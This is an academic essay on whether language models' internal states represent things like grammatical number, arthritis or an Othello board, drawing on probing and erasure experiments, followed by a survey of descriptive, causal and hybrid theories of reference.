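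Freiesleben's definition is less demanding, requiring only coactivation with a concept and a functional role in the network's predictions. A unit that is active on every input could meet both conditions for arthritis without carrying any information about it, since the unit is active whenever arthritis comes up and removing it might well ruin the network's answers about arthritis, along with all its other answers. The definition also has no condition about error. Freiesleben doesn't need one because he means "represents" in the sense in which the letter *m* represents mass in Newton's law of gravity. If a physicist enters the wrong mass for the moon, the physicist's purpose makes it wrong. But a direction that training produced and researchers discovered afterwards has no user whose purpose could do this, so if the direction can be wrong about arthritis, something else has to make it wrong.

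### Probing, erasing and correcting

Millière and Buckner use grammatical number to explain the tests. In Harding's sentence "The man with the children waves at us", the verb must be singular to agree with "man", even though the nearest noun, "children", is plural. The hypothesis is that activations at some layer represent whether the subject is singular or plural.

To test for information, researchers train a probe to read the subject's number off the activations and try it on new sentences. Harding connects the result to information theory. The information that activations *h* carry about a property *Z* is

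I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about the property beforehand and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains once one knows the activation. If half the sentences have singular subjects, H(Z) is 1 bit. A probe's expected loss cannot be lower than the remaining uncertainty, so a probe with an expected loss of 0.2 bits shows that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits about number. A bad probe shows nothing of the kind, since a better one might exist.

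To test whether a model uses a piece of information, researchers erase it and see whether the model gets worse at its task. Before the erasure, a probe might give a probability of 0.98 that the subject is singular. Afterwards, the probe should give about 0.5, and the model should assign "wave" and "waves" about equal probability if it was using that information. Lasri and colleagues ran such an experiment in 2022, and Millière and Buckner report that erasing information about grammatical number directly impaired the model's subject-verb agreement.

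Erasure is difficult because nobody knows in advance how the later layers read the activation, so researchers have to use probes as stand-ins. Harding requires the erasure to make every plausible probe less certain, and suggests concentrating on linear probes no bigger than necessary, but admits that nobody has fully worked out which probes are plausible. If the later layers read number in a way that no probe captures, an erasure could make all the probes less certain but leave the model's verb agreement intact. The same activation may also carry the sentence's grammatical structure. An erasure that damages this structure will disrupt agreement too, because the model can no longer identify which noun is the subject. Researchers therefore need to check that a probe for structure does as well after the erasure as before.

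The test for error starts from a mistake, such as the model giving "wave" instead of "waves" for "the man with the children". If the model misrepresented the subject's number, the probe should classify the activation as plural. If it does, the researchers change the activation so that the probe classifies it as singular, and leave everything else as it was. If the model then gives "waves", they have some evidence that a wrong state caused the wrong verb. If the probe classified the original activation as singular, the fault probably lies in a later step.

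Even a successful correction doesn't settle what the state represented. It may have represented the subject's number incorrectly, or it may have correctly represented the number of the nearest noun, "children", which later layers relied on because the nearest noun usually is the subject. Changing the state to "singular" fixes the verb in either case. Researchers can test these interpretations on sentences in which the subject and the nearest noun differ in number. If the state matches the subject in nearly all of them, it does not represent the number of the nearest noun. But someone could still propose that the state is never wrong because it represents the mixed property of having either a plural subject or one of the distracting nouns that lead this model to produce the wrong verb form.

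### Why information is not enough

Philosophers call this the disjunction problem and usually illustrate it with a frog. Suppose that flies cause 95 of 100 occurrences of a certain state in the frog's brain, and bees cause the other 5. The state is then a fairly reliable sign of a fly and a perfectly reliable sign of a fly or a bee. If states represented whatever they correlate with best, this one would represent FLY-OR-BEE, and the frog would have made no mistakes. Adding a condition about how the frog uses the state does not help, because the frog snaps at both flies and bees.

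On the philosopher Fred Dretske's stricter notion of information, smoke carries the information that there is a fire only if there is one. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out that if representing something required carrying this kind of information about it, nothing could misrepresent. Looser notions, including the one Harding uses, allow exceptions to a correlation but don't determine which exceptions are errors.

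Most theories of representation use a state's function to determine when it is in error. Hearts pump blood and also make a noise, but their function is to pump, because pumping helped past animals survive and so explains why there are still hearts. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) describes how philosophers apply this idea to internal states. The state that makes a frog snap at flies exists today because snapping at flies fed the frog's ancestors, while snapping at bees presumably did not. Its function is therefore to carry information about flies, and it misrepresents when a bee sets it off.

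Theorists disagree about which functions determine what a state represents. Ruth Millikan emphasises the mechanisms that use a representation and what must be true for them to succeed, while Karen Neander emphasises the mechanisms that produce it. Dretske applied the idea to learning within a single life. On his account, a state acquires the function of indicating flies if learning gives it control over a movement because it indicates flies. Shea's account combines exploitable relations between internal states and the world, processes that operate on those states, and a task that the system performs. Natural selection, learning or the individual's survival determines what counts as success at the task by stabilising certain outcomes. Neural network training fits this account easily because it strengthens whatever lowers the loss.

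A state's function can settle what it represents in some cases where correlation cannot. An image classifier trained on pictures in which only basketballs were orange might have a state that responds to anything orange. The training labels recorded whether a picture contained a basketball, and responding to orange lowered the loss because the orange things were basketballs. The frog's state likewise responds to small dark flying things, but evolution preserved the response because those things were flies. By the same reasoning, the classifier's state represents basketballs, and its response to a tangerine is an error.

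Other cases remain open. Flies fed the frog's ancestors because flies are food, so the frog's state could about equally well represent FLY or FOOD, and no training set could favour PLANE over CONNECTED PLANE PARTS. Coelho Mollo and Millière consider such worries misguided if theories of content are meant as scientific explanations. That seems right for planes and their parts, since no response to a picture could be correct on one reading and an error on the other. It is less convincing for the frog, because responding to a scrap of meat would be an error if the state represents flies but not if it represents food.

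Functional theories also have the strange consequence that two networks with identical weights can differ in what they represent. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a "Swamp LLM", an untrained model whose random starting weights happen to match those of a trained model. It produces the same text as the trained model, and every probe, erasure and correction gives the same result. But training never selected any of its states, so on their view none of them represents anything, though even brief training would begin to change that. If they are right, researchers can't find out what a state represents from the weights alone, and also need to know how the model was trained.

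A researcher could avoid this by dropping the condition about error, as *Representation in large language models* (2025) does. Harding had argued that representation should explain a system's successes and misrepresentation its failures. The paper replies that neither explains anything on its own, so tests for representation need not include a capacity for error. This is a fair point about testing, because researchers could have excellent evidence that a state represents number without ever observing it misrepresent number. But once they label the state "number of the subject", they are committed to counting some activations as mistakes, and they still have to explain what makes that label correct.

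The same work objects that Harding makes representation relative to a task. A state might represent number for choosing verbs, but whether it does so for any other task would need a separate investigation. This does make claims about representation less general, but Harding accepts the restriction to avoid deciding what a language model's real task is. That question matters little for grammatical number but a great deal for arthritis.

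### What training can select for

Next-token prediction clearly gives some states a function. A model that tracks whether a subject is singular or plural predicts verbs better, so training favours states that track this. But grammatical number is a property of words, so this example doesn't show that training can also give a state the function of tracking a disease such as arthritis.

The philosopher Patrick Butlin argued in 2021 that training on prediction alone cannot give a model's states functions concerning anything outside language. In a designed system, the function of each part depends on the function of the whole. The language model GPT-3's function was to continue text in a likely way, which required information about words and their patterns. It could therefore represent the word "rash", but not rashes. A medical chatbot could represent rashes, because its function would be to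 diagnose people, and its success would depend on the state of their skin.

Butlin argues that GPT-3's score of 64.3% on a trivia test does not show that it represented facts about the world, because likely sentences tend to be true. GPT-3 could name the king of England before John because sentences saying that John succeeded Richard I are common, and we would expect it to repeat common misconceptions just as readily. People can use GPT-3 to answer questions, but a use does not give a thing a function of the relevant kind unless it helped shape that thing.

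Coelho Mollo and Millière agree that a model needs more than a correlation with the world. The correlation is easy to establish, because some of the people who write about a thing have dealt with it, and the model learns from what they write. It is harder to show that training selects states because of the information they carry about the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière give two arguments that it does, one based on the training that follows pretraining and one based on pretraining itself.

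The argument from post-training starts from people's rankings of responses, and Coelho Mollo and Millière consider a simplified case in which the judges rank only by factual accuracy. Accuracy depends on how things are, not on which words usually follow which, so this training favours states that help the model get the facts right. Those states acquire the function of tracking the facts. A model that often gets things wrong can still have such states, just as a frog that sometimes catches bees can have a state whose function is to track flies. Butlin would probably accept much of this, since he allows that chatbots can represent rashes.

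The argument works best where the judges know the facts. If they all believed that arthritis can occur in muscles, they would prefer responses that repeated the mistake, and training would favour states that track the judges' beliefs. Coelho Mollo and Millière partly avoid this problem by restricting their claim to domains where the training emphasised accuracy. Within those domains, the comparison with the frog supports their claim. The judges' approval directly shaped the model, but they approved true answers largely because those answers were true.

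Grindrod, another philosopher, finds it odd that post-training, a fairly marginal procedure that is not what makes these models impressive, should determine whether their states mean anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that being impressive and having meaningful states are separate matters, since very simple organisms have meaningful states and a complicated system might have none. Their answer is reasonable but incomplete, because it does not specify which states post-training affects. An arthritis direction probably exists before post-training begins, and post-training may leave it unchanged. On Shea's theory, a process can give something a function by reinforcing it, even if the process did not create it. Researchers could look for signs of this by comparing the direction before and after post-training and checking whether erasing it lowers the accuracy that judges rewarded.

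Their argument from pretraining is more ambitious. The same situation can be described in many ways. Patients with the same disease may write that their fingers are stiff until noon, that they can't open jars or that their knuckles have swollen. Tracking the conditions that produce such sentences would use a model's parameters far more efficiently than memorising the sentences one by one. Training to predict the next token therefore favours internal states that track those conditions.

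Efficiency is a good reason to expect a state that correlates with arthritis, but a weaker reason to think that the state has the function of tracking arthritis. Tracking what people write about the disease would work equally well, and better wherever people are wrong, because pretraining rewards reproducing their errors. Coelho Mollo and Millière also limit this argument to domains in which predicting text gives the right kind of feedback, and their main example is a board game.

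Butlin's argument also has a gap, which *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) helps to show. A model that has to continue a text by someone who is bad at geography might start from the true capital of a country and then adjust its answer away from the truth. The model as a whole would still have only the function of predicting text, but one of its steps would have the function of getting the capital right. The function of the whole therefore doesn't determine the functions of the parts, so researchers need to look at how the model produces its answers.

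### Representing by resemblance

A map represents a town partly because the arrangement of marks on paper matches the arrangement of streets. Some philosophers think internal states can represent in a similar way, by structural correspondence. This means that one can pair the states with things in the world so that relations among the states match relations among the things. The best-known example is the "place cells" in rats' brains. Each place cell is most active in one location, and cells for neighbouring locations tend to be active together. According to several models of how mammals plan routes, the brain finds a short path to a goal by running through this network while the animal stands still.

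But correspondences are extremely common. The distances between some states in a frog's brain might happen to match the distances between asteroids in another galaxy. Williams therefore requires that the system exploit the correspondence. The system's processing must be sensitive to the relations among the states, and the system's success must depend on how well those relations match relations in the world.

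Several studies have found correspondences in language models. In 2021 Abdou and colleagues compared a model's activations for colour words with a standard chart of how people perceive colours, and found a modest but statistically significant match. Other researchers found that activations for events lie in roughly chronological order along certain directions. Williams points out that word statistics might explain these findings. People use "turquoise" in much the same contexts as "navy", so a model that had learned only those contexts would also show the match.

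There is better evidence that models are sensitive to relations among their own states. Merullo and colleagues found that a model, when asked for the capital of Poland, added a certain vector to its activation before answering "Warsaw". When they added the same vector in questions about other countries, it tended to push the model towards those countries' capitals, such as Beijing for China. The addition had no effect in 37% of cases.

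It is harder to show that success depends on a match with the world, because one first has to say what success is. Suppose Poland moves its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone hears about it. A model that still answers "Warsaw" is failing if its task is to name capitals, but succeeding if its task is to predict what people write. Williams determines the task from the model's training, as Shea's theory recommends. A model that has only been pretrained has the task of predicting text, while one also trained on people's judgments can have the task of giving true answers.

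A 2023 experiment by Chen and colleagues comes closest to what Williams wants. They trained probes to read a city's latitude and longitude from a model's activations, then pushed the activations away from the correct coordinates. The model became much worse at naming the country a city is in. Pushing the activations towards the correct coordinates helped only slightly. Williams argues that because the models had only been pretrained, the researchers should have measured whether the answers were probable, not whether they were true. Williams also objects that they did not compare how well the activations match real geography with how well they match word statistics.

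To make that comparison, Williams proposes adjusting a model's activations to fit either the facts or the statistics more closely, and seeing which adjustment improves performance more. This works only if the facts and the statistics differ somewhere, which they probably do. For example, "Australia" may well appear near "Sydney" more often than near "Canberra". Until someone runs such a test on a given model, the geographical results show that the model uses something map-like, but not whether it maps the world or the way people write about it.

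### Othello-GPT

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, studied a case where researchers know exactly what there is to represent. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 tiles. A player flips a line of the opponent's discs to their own colour by trapping it between two of their own discs, and every move must flip at least one disc. The researchers trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move from the moves so far. Its vocabulary was 60 tokens, one for each tile that is empty at the start. They gave it no information about the rules, the board or the discs changing colour.

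The researchers trained Othello-GPT on 20 million computer-generated games of random legal moves. On new games, its top-ranked move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To rule out memorisation, they trained another copy without the games that begin with one of the four possible opening moves, which removed a quarter of all possible games. This copy's predictions were illegal only 0.02% of the time on sequences it had never seen.

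Next they trained probes to predict from the activations whether each tile was black, white or empty. The list of moves does not give this directly, since a disc may change colour many times after a player puts it down. The error rate of linear probes never fell below 20%, not much better than their roughly 27% on a network with random weights. Probes with an extra layer were wrong on only 1.7% of tiles at the network's best layer, compared with 26.2% on the random network.

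The researchers then edited the activations until the probe's output showed a different state for one tile, and checked whether the model's predictions now fitted the altered board. They did this in 1,000 positions that can occur in play and 1,000 that cannot, counting the legal moves missing from the predictions and the illegal ones included. The predictions contained an average of 0.12 errors for possible positions and 0.06 for impossible ones. Without the edit, the averages for the same altered boards were 2.68 and 2.59. The impossible positions are the stronger evidence, because the model cannot have learned the legal moves for them from any game.

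Linear probes had failed because Li's team had trained them to detect each disc's colour. Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the model instead represents tiles as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player about to move. Suppose that a number in the activation is +1 for the current player's discs and −1 for the opponent's. A black disc then scores +1 on black's turns and −1 on white's, so no threshold separates black discs from white ones. Giving the linear probe a second number, +1 on black's turns and −1 on white's, does not help, because the colour depends on the product of the two numbers. A linear probe works when trained on the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", and Nanda's team could flip a disc in the model's representation of the board by adding a multiple of the "mine"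 direction to the activation at each layer. Li's team had found the information and shown that the model used it, but had misdescribed its content.

*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) cautions that some of these results may come from the probing method itself. It reports new experiments on seven model families, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5, and presents them as more direct evidence that models trained on Othello moves learn the layout of the board.

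Othello-GPT therefore has states that carry information about the board and that the model uses, and training plausibly selected them for doing so. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that these states have the function of tracking the game, which lies outside the text. But the list of moves completely determines the position, so the text can never misdescribe the board the way a sentence about Poland can misdescribe Poland. And the 20 million random games were never played with discs on a board. The experiments show that prediction can select for tracking something the text never mentions, but they cannot show whether a model would track the text or the world where the two disagree, which is the question that divides Butlin and his critics.

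Later work, Millière and Buckner report, suggests that Othello-GPT works out the position with a "bag of heuristics" rather than one compact, consistent procedure. These heuristics are a large number of separate local rules that sometimes conflict but together usually give the right answer. One such rule might be that if a player has just moved to a certain corner, the disc beside it now belongs to that player. An earlier finding by Li's team fits this account. When they changed the model's representation of a tile at one layer, the next layer tended to change it back, so they had to repeat the edit layer after layer.

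A state can represent a tile even if many clumsy rules produce it, just as a weather map can be accurate even if a hundred amateurs each drew a small part. But the rules are evidence against the stronger claim that the model represents the board as a single whole that obeys the laws of the game. They also suggest the model will make mistakes in unusual positions where the rules conflict. Millière and Buckner add that there is no evidence that Othello-GPT uses its board representation to try out sequences of future moves, which many cognitive scientists would require of a world model.

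### What an intervention supports

*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) concludes from the disc-turning experiments that the board state "causally determines" the model's outputs. This claim is stronger than it may seem. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use a scheme from the computer scientist Judea Pearl to sort such claims into three kinds by the evidence they need. An association claim is that two things occur together. An intervention claim is that changing one thing changes the other, on average, under the conditions tested. A counterfactual claim is about what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different.

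Joshi and colleagues' main example is a model's refusal to answer harmful requests. A successful probe shows that one can decode refusal from a layer. If adding a direction makes the model refuse more often, researchers have found a way to control refusal under the conditions they tried. They have not shown that the direction is the model's mechanism for refusing, since there may be others, or that it will work on new kinds of harmful request. Joshi and colleagues apply the same reasoning to steering in general. The direction may mix several concepts, or may push the model into a state it never enters by itself. Steering can therefore succeed even when the model does not normally use the direction to represent anything.

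Erasure is better evidence of what the model normally relies on, but researchers can misread a negative result. If two states both carry the subject's number, erasing one may not affect verb agreement even if the model was using it. A positive result shows only that the model relied on the erased information in the sentences tested, and other parts of the network may matter just as much.

Correcting a wrong state leads to the counterfactual claim that if this state had been "singular", the model would have given "waves" for this sentence. Joshi and colleagues regard counterfactuals as the hardest claims to establish. In one respect they are easier to establish for a network than for a medical patient, because researchers can rerun the identical sentence with one state changed. But it is hard to know that they changed only the grammatical number. If the intervention also changed which noun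 the model treats as the subject, that may have corrected the verb instead.

Researchers often write as if they had stronger evidence than they do. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers and found that readers could take about half of them to say more than the methods supported. Their count depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes", which they treat as potentially a strong causal claim but many researchers use more loosely. Joshi and colleagues blame the field's unsettled vocabulary and do not conclude that the findings are unreliable.

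These causal experiments cannot determine what a state represents without a theory of content. Even a flawless experiment showing that one state alone controls the model's verb forms would not settle whether that state represents the number of the subject or some mixed property that fits the same cases.

### Representations that are not concepts

Cells in the human visual cortex respond to edges. Their responses carry information about edges that later processing uses, and evolution selected them for this, so they represent edges by every standard considered here. They also sometimes misrepresent, as when people see the outline of a triangle that nobody drew. Yet a baby whose visual cortex works normally may lack the concept EDGE, and without it can't wonder whether a table has one. Philosophers say that such states have non-conceptual content, meaning that they represent something without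 using a concept that the thinker can use in other thoughts.

The states that track tiles in Othello-GPT are probably like this. As far as the experiments show, they only help select legal moves. Nothing suggests that the model could use its state for a tile to compare two games, or to consider what would follow if the rules changed. The same could be true of the clinic's direction. It might track arthritis, have its function because judges rewarded accurate medical answers, and cause a mistake when a patient describes a sprained ankle. The researchers could then say that the model represents arthritis, even if the direction only made certain words more likely, but they could not yet say that it has the concept ARTHRITIS.

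## Descriptive, causal and hybrid theories of reference

Even if the clinic's direction is part of a concept, the researchers still have to ask whether that concept refers to arthritis. Philosophers who hold functional theories of content try to answer such questions from the history of an internal state. An older debate, mostly about words, concerns what makes "arthritis" refer to a disease of the joints, "tiger" to a species and "Gödel" to a particular logician. Some philosophers think a word refers to whatever fits the description its speakers have in mind. Others think it refers to whatever a causal chain connects it to, and some think both matter. The debate is about concepts too if, as many philosophers assume, a speaker's word refers to whatever the speaker's concept refers to.

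### Descriptions

Until the 1970s, all the popular theories of reference were description theories, according to *The Reference of Proper Names* (Devitt and Porot, 2018). If a speaker thinks of gold as a yellow, shiny, malleable metal, for example, the word "gold" refers to whatever fits that description. Many descriptivists preferred a loose cluster of descriptions, with the word referring to whatever fits the cluster best. Description theories explain how people can talk about Aristotle, whom they never met, and how astronomers could discover that Hesperus is Phosphorus, since the two names go with different descriptions.

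In *Naming and Necessity*, Kripke (1980) argued that people can refer to things they cannot uniquely describe. Many people know only that Richard Feynman was a famous physicist. That description also fits his colleague Murray Gell-Mann, but when these people say "Feynman", they are talking about Feynman. Philosophers call this the argument from ignorance.

Kripke also gives an argument from error. Most people who have heard of Kurt Gödel know him only as the man who proved that arithmetic is incomplete. Suppose Gödel had stolen the proof from a dead friend called Schmidt. Schmidt would then fit the description, so a description theory implies that these people have been talking about Schmidt. Kripke thinks it obvious that they have been talking about Gödel and saying something false about him.

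Similar arguments apply to kinds. *Concepts and Reference* (Jylkkä, 2008) uses the example of gold heated until it becomes a gas. It is no longer yellow, shiny or malleable, but it is still gold. *Testing the Reference of Biological Kind Terms* (Devitt and Porter, 2021) retells a case of Kripke's in which an optical illusion has fooled everybody, and tigers actually have three legs and no stripes. Kripke holds that "tiger" would still refer to these animals.

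Descriptivists can look for a better description, such as "the man people call 'Feynman'". But that works only if some people refer to Feynman in another way, since otherwise everybody would be relying on everybody else. David Lewis more carefully put causal links inside the description, so that "Feynman" might refer to whoever stands at the origin of the chain through which the speaker acquired the name. *Functionalism as a Species of Reduction* (2020) calls this causal descriptivism. Lewis argued that it handles the puzzle cases at least as well as a causal theory does. It probably does, but the description no longer seems to explain why the name refers to Feynman. The description is true of him only because the chain exists, and a child who has never thought about such chains can still refer to him.

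Devitt and Porter add that description theories cannot explain how every word refers. One can explain what "bachelor" refers to by appeal to "adult unmarried male", but then one has to explain what "male" refers to. For the chain of explanations to end, some words must connect to the world in another way. A great many words could still refer by description.

### Baptism and borrowing

On Kripke's alternative picture, someone first names a thing, in what he calls an initial baptism, and other people pick up the name and pass it on. As long as each new speaker intends to use the name for whatever the previous speaker used it for, the chain of speakers leads back to the thing and the name refers to it, no matter what people later believe about it. The baptism may involve a description. Yang (2017), in *On Causal Theories of Proper Names*, imagines someone who names a baby John by describing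 him as the one in the red hat. The description picks out the baby on that occasion, but the name still refers to him after the hat comes off.

A speaker names a kind by pointing at samples. Kripke imagines someone declaring that gold is the substance that those items over there, or almost all of them, are instances of. "Gold" then refers to anything with the same underlying nature as the samples, so it covers gaseous gold. Michael Devitt and Kim Sterelny developed this picture into what is now called the causal-historical theory. They call the original naming "grounding" and the passing of the name from one speaker to another "reference borrowing".

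In 1973, Gareth Evans objected that an unbroken chain can lead back to the wrong referent. "Madagascar" once named part of the African mainland. Marco Polo misunderstood this and applied the name to the island, although he presumably meant to use it as his informants did. Kripke's picture seems to imply that people who say "Madagascar" today are talking about the mainland. Evans proposed instead that a speaker's use of a name refers to the dominant causal source of the information the speaker associates with it. Most of what people believe about Madagascar comes from the island, so on this view they are talking about the island. Evans added that something bears a name in a community only if it is common knowledge there that people use the name for that thing.

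Yang classes Evans's theory as a hybrid because it involves both causes and what is in the speaker's mind. Devitt and Porter say it was never a hybrid, and they are right on the usual definition. A hybrid theory requires some description to be true of the referent, whereas Evans only requires the speaker's information to come from the referent. So under his theory, someone whose beliefs about Madagascar were all garbled versions of facts about the island would still refer to it.

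Yang objects to Evans's theory because the dominant source can be the wrong one. Suppose a young writer invents a life story for an author he calls J. D. Salinger, unaware that there is a real one, and a dishonest publisher sells it as a biography. If the book became famous enough, most of what people associated with "Salinger" would come from the young writer, and on Evans's theory they would be referring to him. Devitt explains the Madagascar case differently. He holds that a name can have many groundings, because a speaker grounds it again by using it for something they are perceiving. As more people used "Madagascar" on or near the island, groundings in the island came to outnumber the old ones, and the reference shifted.

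### Twin Earth and the arthritis patient

Putnam (1973) imagined a planet, Twin Earth, that is just like Earth except for the liquid in its lakes and seas. The liquid looks, tastes and behaves like water, and the inhabitants call it "water", but it has a long and complicated chemical formula, which Putnam shortens to XYZ. An Earthling called Oscar has a double there, with the same sensations and the same inner monologue. deRosset (2024) breaks Putnam's argument down into these claims:

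- Oscar's word "water" applies to H₂O and not to XYZ.
- His double's word "water" applies to XYZ and not to H₂O.
- The two men are in the same psychological state.

If all of these claims are true, a speaker's psychological state does not determine what his words apply to. The argument depends on the judgment that XYZ is not water, which most philosophers have found obvious.

Putnam also pointed out that he could not tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still referred to elms. He explained this by a division of linguistic labour. Every community has words that many people use but only some know how to apply, and the rest rely on those who do. This extends the borrowing in Kripke's picture, since speakers depend on living experts as well as on whoever introduced the word.

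Tyler Burge's 1979 argument is about a patient who has had arthritis for years and has many true beliefs about it. The patient comes to believe that it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him this is impossible, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The patient accepts the correction and asks what is wrong with his thigh.

Burge then imagines the same patient in a community where doctors and everyone else use "arthritis" for a wider group of ailments, including the one in his thigh. His body, sensations and habits of speech are the same, but when he says "I have arthritis in my thigh", he is now saying something true, and he is not talking about arthritis. Burge concludes that the man in this second community has no beliefs about arthritis, because nobody there has the concept. The man's beliefs therefore differ between the two communities, although everything inside him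 is the same. Philosophers call this view social externalism.

Unlike Putnam's case, Burge's needs no hidden chemistry, so it applies to words such as "sofa" and "contract" as well as to natural kind terms. It also avoids a small flaw in the Twin Earth story, which is that Oscar and his double cannot be exact physical duplicates because human bodies consist largely of water.

Burge's argument is strongest for speakers who defer to others about what their words mean. The patient gives up his belief about his thigh because he meant by "arthritis" whatever doctors mean by it. One could object that he never had the concept ARTHRITIS, only a private concept that also covers thighs, and that he was wrong only about which word expresses it. But then his belief would have been true, and he would have had no reason to give it up. There would be a much better case for a private concept if he had said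 that he used the word in his own way.

Nearly all philosophers now accept externalism, the view that the content of a concept can depend on the thinker's surroundings. The New Statesman (2025) quotes Sarah Sawyer as saying, "We're all externalists now." Segal, in *Reference, Causal Powers, Externalist Intuitions and Unicorns*, accepts externalism for concepts of individuals but denies it for lay concepts of kinds such as WATER and TIGER.

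### Which kind, if any

Someone who points at an animal to name a kind is pointing at a member of many kinds. An echidna is also a monotreme (a mammal that lays eggs), a mammal and a vertebrate. If "echidna" refers to everything with the same underlying nature as the sample, it is unclear which nature that is. In 1983 Sterelny named this the qua problem, after the Latin for "as". The speaker names the animal as an echidna and not as a mammal, and a causal theory has to explain what makes that so. Names of individuals raise the same problem. *The Qua Problem and the Proposed Solutions* (Jutronić 2019) repeats Devitt's example of his cat Nana. Someone who names her as she peers round a corner sees only part of her, and only for a moment, but the name refers to the whole cat.

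Devitt and Sterelny's tentative solution is that the person who grounds a term must, at some level, think of the thing under a general category such as "animal" or "material object". People who later borrow the term don't need to think of the thing this way. This makes the theory a hybrid, since reference now requires both a causal link and a description that is true of the thing.

A requirement of this kind would also explain why some words refer to nothing. Eighteenth-century chemists thought that burning things give off a substance they called phlogiston, but no such substance exists. Something real in the fires did cause what the chemists saw, so a causal theorist has to explain why "phlogiston" does not refer to that cause. A hybrid theorist can answer that nothing present fit the chemists' description.

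The solution is less satisfying for echidnas. Thinking "animal" rules out the echidna's spines and its momentary stages as the referent, but does not settle whether the term refers to echidnas or to mammals. Thinking "species of animal" would, but then something must have given "species" its reference. Either that took another description, which raises the same question, or some terms can get their reference without one. Children also learn "dog" before they learn "animal", which would be odd if they needed the general category first. Jutronić reports that Devitt and Sterelny felt torn about this, and that Devitt later wondered whether the problem belonged to psychology rather than philosophy.

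Some philosophers have therefore tried to solve the qua problem with causes alone. In 1992 Richard Miller proposed that a speaker names kangaroos if the sample animal, by virtue of being a kangaroo, causes the speaker to acquire a reliable ability to recognise kangaroos. Jutronić objects that the sample also has the causal powers of a marsupial, and that nothing in Miller's account selects one kind over the other.

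A more recent defence borrows an idea from Marion Godman, Antonella Mallozzi and David Papineau. They call a property super-explanatory if it explains why the members of a kind share so many other properties, as water's molecular structure does. Someone who points at a cat and says "cat" perceives its whiskers, its hunting and many other features. Being a cat, which is a matter of genes, ancestry and development, explains nearly all of these features. Being a mammal explains only some of them, and having whiskers explains hardly any. So "cat" refers to cats, even if the speaker was not thinking of the animal as anything in particular. To name animals in general, the speaker would have to point at a variety of them.

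This has the advantage of avoiding the regress of descriptions. But suppose the cat is a Siamese. Being a Siamese explains everything that being a cat explains, and also explains the pale coat and dark ears, so the speaker seems to have named the breed. A defender could reply that the word comes to refer to cats in general once people apply it to other cats, but then it did not do so at first. The approach also does not explain why "cat" refers to cats rather than to their temporal stages, and its defenders concede that highly theoretical words such as "phlogiston" depend on descriptions.

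Causal theories explain differently why some ordinary words fail to refer. "Witch" refers to nothing because the people accused of witchcraft shared no underlying property that made them a kind. In an example from the philosopher Amie Thomasson, ornithologists discover what they take to be a new type of sparrow in the Florida Keys and call it the Key sparrow. The birds are robots that a glory-hungry birdwatcher planted there. Thomasson says that there are no Key sparrows. But the robots share a design, so on the purely causal view the ornithologists have accidentally named a kind of robot. People might adopt the word for the robots or they might drop it, and it is hard to see what besides their choice could decide who is right.

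### Ways to combine the two factors

"Hybrid" covers several theories, which give different answers when the causal link and the description come apart. One can compare them with a story that Devitt and Porter adapted from an earlier experiment by Shaun Nichols and colleagues. In the Middle Ages, early biologists described an animal they called the catoblepas. It was like a bull, with scales on its back, poisonous breath and a head so heavy that it always hung down. Historians have now discovered that the biologists had seen wildebeest and misdescribed them. Changing the story produces the other possible cases:

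| | Description true | Description false |
|---|---|---|
| **Causal link** | The biologists saw scaly animals with poisonous breath and described them correctly. | The biologists saw wildebeest and described them wrongly. |
| **No causal link** | The biologists made the animal up, and explorers later find one exactly like it. | The biologists made the animal up, and had never heard of wildebeest. |

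In each case one can ask whether "catoblepas" refers to the animals in question:

| Theory | Link, true description | Link, false description | No link, true description | No link, false description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Causal | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Hybrid, both factors necessary | Yes | No | No | No |
| Hybrid, either factor sufficient | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
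| Hybrid, weighted | Yes | Only if the link has enough weight | Only if the description has enough weight | No |
| Ambiguity | Yes, in both senses | Yes in the causal sense, no in the descriptive | No in the causal sense, yes in the descriptive | No, in both senses |

The simplest hybrid theories do badly with Kripke's example. A causal chain connects "Gödel" to Gödel, but the associated description fits Schmidt. If both factors are necessary, the name refers to neither man, and if either is enough, it refers to both.

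A weighted theory can choose between them. Let *C* be 1 if there is a causal link and 0 if there is not, let *D* be the share of the description that is true, and let *w* be the weight of the link. The word refers to the thing if

*wC* + (1 − *w*)*D* ≥ *t*

where *t* is some threshold. With *w* = 0.7, the four cases in the table score 1, 0.7, 0.3 and 0. A threshold of 0.5 then gives the same answers as the causal theory, while 0.8 makes both factors necessary and 0.2 makes either sufficient. The weighted theory is more distinctive when a description is partly true. With *w* = 0.4 and *t* = 0.6, a linked animal scores 0.4 if the description is wholly false, which is too low, but 0.7 if half of it is true. Wildebeest do have large horned heads, which they often hold low to graze, so the biologists were not wrong about everything. Nobody has measured such weights, and the numbers only illustrate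 how the factors could trade off.

An ambiguity theory holds that the word has two meanings, one descriptive and one causal, and that its reference depends on which one the speaker intends. A hybrid theory holds that it has one meaning that combines descriptive and causal factors. Devitt and Porter think that when these factors conflict, there may be no fact about whether the word refers to the thing.

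The answers also depend on which description a theory requires. Devitt and Sterelny require both a causal link and a description, but the description can be as general as "animal", and only the person who grounds the term needs it. Wildebeest are animals, so on their theory "catoblepas" can refer to wildebeest even though wildebeest have no scales or poisonous breath. Lewis's causal descriptivism should agree with the causal theory in all four cases, so we cannot use judgments about those cases to decide between the two theories.

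### Experiments on ordinary speakers

For decades, philosophers used their own intuitions about such cases as evidence. In 2004, Edouard Machery and colleagues asked other people about cases involving names and found considerable variation in their judgments, some of it between cultures. Genone and Lombrozo (2012), in *Concept possession, experimental semantics, and hybrid theories of reference*, extended this work to concepts of natural kinds and of nominal kinds (kinds that depend on a definition, such as bachelors). In two experiments, they found that both descriptive and causal information contributed to people's judgments, with no reliable difference between natural and nominal kinds.

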